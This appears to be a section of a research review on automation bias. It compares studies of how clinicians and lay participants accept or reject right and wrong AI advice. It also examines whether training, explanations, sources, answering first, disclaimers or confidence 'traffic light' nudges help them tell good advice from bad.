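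To separate them, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with and without errors in the advice. They could then measure the effect of the course by comparing how much the errors lowered performance in trained and untrained physicians. Such trials are hard to find. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later trial by the same research group, also used trained physicians, but it tested nudges, not the training itself.

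A 2024 Japanese study, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, had a comparison group but tested something closer to a prompt than a course. Physicians read 20 medical histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and gave up to three diagnoses of their own. For each history, half of the physicians also had to say whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list. The researchers hoped this would make physicians' trust match the AI's accuracy.

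The extra question did not improve diagnostic accuracy. Physicians who answered it also overestimated the AI's accuracy by roughly 30%. One likely reason is that nobody told them whether they were trusting it too much. The physicians saw the list together with the history, so this study did not measure disagreement either.

### Access to a model with and without a course

Physicians do not automatically benefit from a good model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 physicians (26 attendings and 24 residents) had an hour to work through up to six clinical vignettes. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically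 significant. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the model alone scored 92%.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial by the researchers who ran the Pakistani one, with a very different result. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025. All 60 physicians first received AI training that included specific instruction on language models. The researchers then randomly assigned physicians to work through up to six vignettes with or without a model, and 58 completed the study.

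| | Goh and colleagues | Trial in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| AI course before the test | No | Yes, for everyone |
| Physicians without the model | 74% | 42.6% |
| Physicians with the model | 76% | 71.4% |
| Model alone | 92% | About 83% |

In Goh's trial, unassisted physicians scored 18 points below the model alone, and access to the model raised physicians' scores by two points. In the Pakistani trial, the gap was 40 points and access raised scores by about 29. Both groups of physicians there had taken the course, so the trial measured the effect of access to the model among trained physicians, not the effect of training.

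Physicians with the model scored almost the same in both trials, but scores without it differed greatly. The Pakistani physicians may have gained more because they scored lower without the model, and they could have achieved that gain just by accepting its answers. The trials also used different physicians and vignettes, so any comparison between them is uncertain.

Trained physicians who received flawed advice on half their vignettes scored 73.3% in one Pakistani trial, while trained physicians with no model scored 42.6% in the other. If the vignettes and scoring were similar, physicians may have been better off with partly wrong advice than with none. The trial with flawed advice had no group without ChatGPT, so Qazi and colleagues could not test this directly.

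Neither access trial compared physicians' diagnoses before and after they used the model, so neither measured disagreement with it. It is therefore unclear whether the physicians in Goh's trial rejected good advice from GPT-4 or never got it because of how they questioned the model.

Later studies suggest that Goh's result does not hold for every task. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. In its own randomised experiment, an assistant that made suggestions while physicians talked to simulated patients improved diagnostic accuracy. Physicians also seemed to rely too much on its wrong suggestions, but the estimate was too imprecise to show how often.

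### Does clinical experience protect?

Experience could make clinicians less willing to accept any advice, or better at telling right advice from wrong. The clearest evidence for the second possibility comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggested ratings from an AI system. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

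| | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. If experience had simply made them reject more suggestions, they should have done worse than the inexperienced radiologists when the suggestion was right, but they did slightly better. Their experience seems to have made them better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

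Experience still gave only weak protection against misleading suggestions. These figures imply that, across the 40 mammograms, the very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time and the inexperienced ones about 62%. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, so even the best readers were barely more accurate than the suggestions. The very experienced radiologists were right on 45.5% of the 12 misleading cases, and would presumably have done much better without the suggestions. The experiment measured how people responded to right and wrong advice, but not how they resolved disagreements with it.

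A rating can also change for good reasons. In 2026, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiology residents changed their first rating of a mammogram, or their confidence in it, after seeing an AI's output. Residents changed the rating about as often because the AI had pointed out something they had missed as because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A resident who becomes surer of her rating without finding anything new in the image may be less likely to look again.

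### Students and qualified radiographers

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones, using data from 2021. Participants looked at X-rays of arms and hands and said whether they saw anything abnormal. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis and its confidence, and could change their answer each time. The researchers could therefore tell when the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but they reported averages for each group, not the outcomes of individual disagreements.

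| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Said the AI's diagnosis changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

The qualified radiographers changed their minds significantly less often than the students. They gained about as much from right advice and appear to have lost less from wrong advice. As in the mammography experiment, this looks more like a better ability to tell right advice from wrong than a general reluctance to switch.

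The accuracy figures are less reliable than the switching rates. Each participant judged only three examinations, and 43% of participants viewed them on a phone. The "before" and "after" figures also measure different things, because participants first judged one image at a time but gave their last answer for a whole examination of two or more images. Someone who missed a fracture from one angle might see it from another and improve without the AI's help. Participants did judge all the images together before they saw the AI's diagnosis, but the researchers left those answers out of the analysis. The reported gains from right advice may therefore be too large, and the reported losses from wrong advice too small.

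Both groups trusted the AI less by the end, with trust falling 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5. This was sensible, because the AI was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations.

### Smaller and less consistent results

A study of autism diagnosis found a more dramatic result, but on much less evidence. In the June 2026 preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues asked 21 clinicians to decide whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. About half had completed their medical training, and none had any formal education in AI. Each read four real case files. For two of them, a program underlined behaviours linked to autism and suggested a decision.

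| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 11 of 16 decisions right | 0 of 4 |
| Medical training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

The effect of wrong advice differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.031). Leroy and colleagues conclude that trainees rely too much on AI and that experienced clinicians can be too sceptical of it. But the second column contains only ten decisions. Even if trainees got 40% of such cases right on average, they would get all four wrong about one time in eight.

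The researchers had meant to remove the diagnosis from every file, but in one of the two cases with wrong advice, they left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The program suggested that the child did not have autism. This case accounts for six of the ten decisions, and four of those six clinicians followed the program even though the file contained the answer. Without the program, three of four trainees judged the case correctly, while both fully trained clinicians got it wrong. These are too few decisions to establish how clinical training affects reliance. Each clinician read each file only once, either with or without the program, so the researchers could not observe individual disagreements.

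A much larger study found no clear benefit of experience. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), more than 200 dermatologists each classified 24 cases, saw an AI's advice and answered again, so the researchers could see when they disagreed with the AI. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points when the advice was right and fell by about seven when it was wrong. Overall improvement did not differ significantly between dermatologists with less than five years' experience and those with more. That measure combines gains from right advice with losses from wrong advice, so the groups could still have differed in how they handled wrong advice.

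Experience can help only if clinicians use it before the AI influences them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of research at the university, reports that both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. The effect was particularly strong in physicians who first saw an explanation from a language model.

### When the advice is plainly unsafe

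Clinicians are much better at rejecting advice that conflicts sharply with what they know. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommended doses and then chose again, so the researchers could observe disagreement directly.

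The researchers invented the six recommendations and made two of them unsafe, with doses far too high or too low. Physicians also had to say whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if we include those for which physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

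The physicians handled wrong suggestions far better than the radiologists did, probably because the errors were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of unsafe doses may have made physicians look better at stopping them. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians suggest that they recognised the errors from what they already knew. They looked longer at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's data. Recognising errors this way works for a dangerous dose, but it might not work for the subtle errors that Qazi and colleagues inserted.

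Physicians sometimes rejected advice but were still influenced by it. Festor and colleagues also measured how much weight physicians gave to the recommended doses, using the formula from the research on advice-taking, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician might refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still move her own dose towards it. Rejecting a safe recommendation is also not always under-reliance, because doctors disagree about the best dose for each patient.

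Physicians with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and senior physicians stopped 83%, a difference that was not significant. The junior physicians asked for a second opinion much more often (70% compared with 28%). When we count those requests, junior physicians stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and senior physicians 91%. Less experienced clinicians may therefore be able to make up for their inexperience by asking for help, provided a colleague is available. In the simulation the nurse also tried to talk physicians out of their decision, and the only two who gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation were junior.

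Experience in AI research had no measurable effect on the main results either. About a fifth of the physicians, roughly eight people, had such experience, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. Having worked on AI research is also different from having learned to check an AI system's advice.

### An exercise for medical students

Medical schools have begun to combine teaching about AI with clinical practice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students an introductory lecture on AI's abilities and limits. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a patient, discussed the case with a chatbot and ranked them again. The two rankings show how each student's first view changed, but not whether the chatbot had contradicted it.

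After using the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Average accuracy improved, and weaker students gained the most. Part of their gain could be regression to the mean, and all the students had more time to think before they ranked the diagnoses again.

The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because students rated how strong the influence was, not whether it was good. A student who had switched to a wrong diagnosis could accurately report that the AI had changed her mind.

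Every student heard the lecture first, so the exercise cannot show whether the lecture helped. A medical school could easily test this by giving half the students the lecture before the case and the other half after it. All would still receive the same teaching, and their two rankings would show whether the lecture had changed how they used the chatbot.

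## Does changing how advice is given work better than training?

Even a well-trained radiologist has to remember what she learned when a doubtful AI marking appears. A hospital could instead change what she sees with each marking, or the order in which she sees it. These changes reach every user and stay in place on busy days. But like a general lesson about AI, they can change how readily people accept advice without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

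### Reasons for a single answer

Many developers add an explanation to each piece of advice, hoping people will notice when the reasons are poor. In the 2024 experiment *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 274 participants identified the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. They answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own, so the researchers observed disagreement directly. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photographs, about as often as the participants were on their own.

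One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw highlights on the parts of the photograph that contributed most to that answer. A third saw the two photographs from the AI's training data that were most similar by the AI's measure, and a fourth saw two such photographs with highlights. In the table, r is again the share of right corrections accepted, and s is the share of wrong corrections rejected.

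| | First accuracy | Final accuracy | r | s | d′ (rough calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% | 1.0 |
| Highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% | 0.5 |
| Similar examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% | 0.8 |
| Highlighted examples | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% | 0.6 |

Advice helped every group, but explanations added nothing to that benefit. People who saw examples accepted significantly more right corrections than people who saw only highlights, and rejected significantly fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. The last column gives no sign that explanations helped people tell right corrections from wrong ones, but it is calculated from group averages and is too rough to show that explanations made them worse at it.

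Examples can make a wrong answer persuasive because the software picks past images that resemble the current one. If it mistakes a surgical scar on a scan for a tumour, it may show the radiologist two past tumours that look just like the scar. She would see a resemblance whether or not the software was right.

The participants also used the AI's explanations to guess what it would answer for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, people shown examples guessed its answer 34 percentage points more often than people shown highlights. Examples therefore helped people predict the AI's mistakes, but in the main task they led people to accept more of them, which suggests that predicting a system's answer and judging whether to believe it are different skills.

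### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually give reasons without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such reasons on 308 US adults in August 2024. Each participant answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity, and four of the eight were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

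| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with the right answers and lowering it with the wrong ones.

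Participants did not answer before seeing Theta's answer, so the experiment measured whether they accepted it, not how they responded to disagreement. This explains why, in the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer was often the one that people would have guessed anyway.

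Participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time. Those who did could check the claim directly, and 45 people wrote that they had not followed Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. The sources were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. If a model cited pages that didn't support its answer, the links would protect people less, especially those who treat the presence of a link as a sign of quality.

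People can still catch a wrong answer if the error is visible in the explanation. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but its explanation put 213 million of the continent's 430 million people there, about half. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained such a contradiction than when there was no explanation. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations they had prepared contained a contradiction, however. The Estonian students in Puppart and Aru's experiment often missed similar slips.

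Evidence from medicine is similar. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias among clinicians, and that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check. For the radiologist, the equivalent of a good source would be a button that opens the patient's older scan beside the marking. She would still have to examine the older scan properly, as the spacecraft experiments showed.

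### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people think before they can accept advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several versions, which made people wait for the AI's answer, ask for it, or give their own answer first. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, report that in that early work, answering first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. They also cite a 2022 study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first.

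Their own experiment, published in March 2026, found the opposite. The 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They read the records of 15 second-year students, including grades, family background and tuition debt, and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out. An AI predicted each student's outcome and was wrong about four. About half of the participants saw the prediction together with the record, and the others had to give their own answer before seeing the prediction.

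People who answered first accepted wrong predictions significantly more often than people who saw the prediction at once. For example, on a case where half of those who saw the prediction at once accepted a wrong one, about 61% of those who answered first would have done so. Those who answered first also agreed slightly more with the AI overall, though the difference was just short of significant. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance in either group.

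Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. A prediction may also draw more attention on a separate screen, followed by a request to answer again, than beside a table of grades. The stakes were imaginary, participants received a fixed fee, and only four predictions were wrong, so the result may not carry over to a hospital. In the research that Columbia DBMI describes, by contrast, physicians who saw the AI's suggestion first deferred more.

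These conflicting results also affect the evidence on training, because asking people for a first view may itself change how they respond to advice. A radiologist whose system marks the scan before she opens it may therefore behave differently from participants in any experiment that recorded first views.

### Disclaimers, highlights and hints

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared three additions to a language model's advice. This is the disclaimer experiment Peters and Scharlau cited in its 2024 version. The researchers recruited 400 people online to answer two difficult questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, so the researchers could see when they disagreed with the advice.

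One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the advice followed by a reminder to verify it, because the model might not have the full context. A third saw the advice with red and pink highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth read GPT-4o's reasoning without its conclusion and had to work out which answer it supported.

On the law school questions, the advice was right about half the time. Here, s covers every disagreement in which the advice was wrong, even if the person's first view was also wrong.

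| | r | s | d′ (rough calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 0.4 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 63% | 0.5 |

Highlights and hidden answers made people reject significantly more wrong advice, but they also seem to have made people reject more right advice. Only the disclaimer led people to reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice. Bo and colleagues judged each addition by dividing the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

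That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared the ratio 12 times across the two tasks, counting three definitions of reliance for the jars, and only this comparison was significant. The disclaimer did not significantly raise final accuracy on the law school questions, and it did not improve the ratio on the jars. Like any general warning, it can help only by prompting people to check, and they may stop noticing it after a few weeks, which the researchers call alarm fatigue.

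People accepted useful advice on the jars much less often when the answer was withheld and they had to finish the model's calculation themselves. If we count any movement towards the advice as accepting it, they did so in 67% of cases, compared with 91% for plain advice. Some may have decided that the sum was not worth the effort.

Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people had made the right decision about following the advice. Across all four groups, their confidence on the law school questions rose more after wrong decisions than after right ones.

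### Second opinions and advice that adapts

Asking a second person to settle the disagreement produced a clear gain in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. We can use their reported averages to work out where it came from.

| In disagreements between the first person and the AI | First person decides | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
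| Sided with the AI when it was wrong | 20% | 53% |
| d′ | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Ended up right | 52% | 62% |

The second person was hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. She sided with the AI far more often because she had no earlier answer to defend, and this helped because the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. Always following the AI would have done equally well on average. This kind of second opinion corrects the threshold for accepting the AI's advice, but it takes another person's time. To get better at telling right advice from wrong, the hospital would need a colleague who makes different errors from the system or knows more than the radiologist.

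An interface could also correct the threshold by adapting to the user's current trust. If the radiologist had been rejecting too many markings, it could show her reasons to accept the next one, and if she had been accepting everything, it could show her reasons to reject it. The tendency of explanations to increase acceptance indiscriminately would then be useful for people who trust the AI too little. However, the software would need a measure of her trust. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people's stated trust was only weakly related to how often they switched to the AI's answer (a correlation of 0.25), so a questionnaire would be a poor basis for choosing what to show. Her recent decisions would be a better basis, if the hospital soon learned which markings had been right.

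Advice can adapt to the case as well as to the person. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking people for an initial judgment only when the system's confidence is low. This would save time on easy cases, but it would not warn people when the system is confident and wrong.

### A nudge for trained physicians

In a preprint posted on 2 June 2026, Qazi and colleagues describe the most relevant test of changing how AI advice is presented, a randomised trial with 72 physicians in Pakistan who had already had AI training. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The trial assigned half the physicians to see the recommendations alone and the other half to see them with a nudge, a change to the interface that steers people without restricting their choices.

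The nudge had two parts. The first stated how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical test questions. The second gave a numerical rating and a traffic light for the particular recommendation. The researchers had asked three language models from different companies how confident they were in it, and averaged the answers. According to the plan that Qazi and colleagues registered, the colours worked as follows:

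- Red meant that the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above the usual accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident, although a standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, confidence ratings of 95%, 92% and 80% would average 89%, and the light would be red.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016), as graded by reviewers who did not know which physicians had seen it. The true benefit could range from slight to large, but the nudge improved the quality of decisions, which few of the other changes did.

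The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the nudge added about 15 points on each of those. It may also have lowered scores on the sound recommendations, if some of them carried a red or orange light. The average does not separate these possibilities. The trial also compared final scores, not diagnoses before and after the advice, so it did not measure disagreement.

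Only the traffic light could have improved discrimination, because it varies from case to case. Even then, the three models had to detect the errors. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it cannot show which one had an effect.

The traffic light may also have detected errors more easily in the study than it would in a hospital, because the researchers had planted them. One of the three models in the registered plan was GPT-5.1, which also produced the recommendations. It might well flag a mistake that somebody else had inserted, but it would be less likely to flag its own, and models from other companies may share some of those mistakes. A green light on a wrong recommendation could then make a physician more confident in it.

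### Aids added to training

Every physician in the nudge trial had completed at least ten hours of training with a language model, including practice in evaluating its output. The trial therefore shows that physicians can still improve after such training and that an aid can help them do so. This fits the group's earlier trial, in which errors misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. Because the nudge trial included no untrained physicians, it does not show whether the nudge works better than training or whether physicians need training to benefit from the nudge.

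The trial compared only training alone with training plus the nudge, so it can't show whether the two work better together. Researchers would also need to test untrained physicians, with and without the nudge. Suppose that physicians with neither score 60%, and that training and the nudge each add eight points on their own. If physicians with both score 76%, the benefits add up. A score of 84% would mean that each makes the other more useful, and 70% would mean that their benefits largely overlap.

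A few older experiments included both training and a change to the interface. Training worked better than the interface change only in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation (2000), where the change was the single word "Verify". In He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's 2023 experiment, neither the tutorial nor the highlighted phrases made a detectable difference overall. Ma and colleagues (2024) compared feedback against a prompt to consider the opposite answer, but their comparison involved no AI advice. In Lai, Liu and Tan's 2020 experiment, coloured words helped people who had already taken a tutorial, so the aid improved on training alone, as it did in the nudge trial.

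Training could plausibly make some aids more useful. In Suresh and colleagues' 2020 experiment, people with weaker maths tended to misread probabilities that should have warned them. Bo and colleagues think practice might help people interpret highlighted words, which in their experiment marked the model's uncertainty about its wording, not its facts. With the traffic light, a physician who knows that three models can share a mistake has a reason to recheck a green recommendation that does not fit the patient's symptoms.
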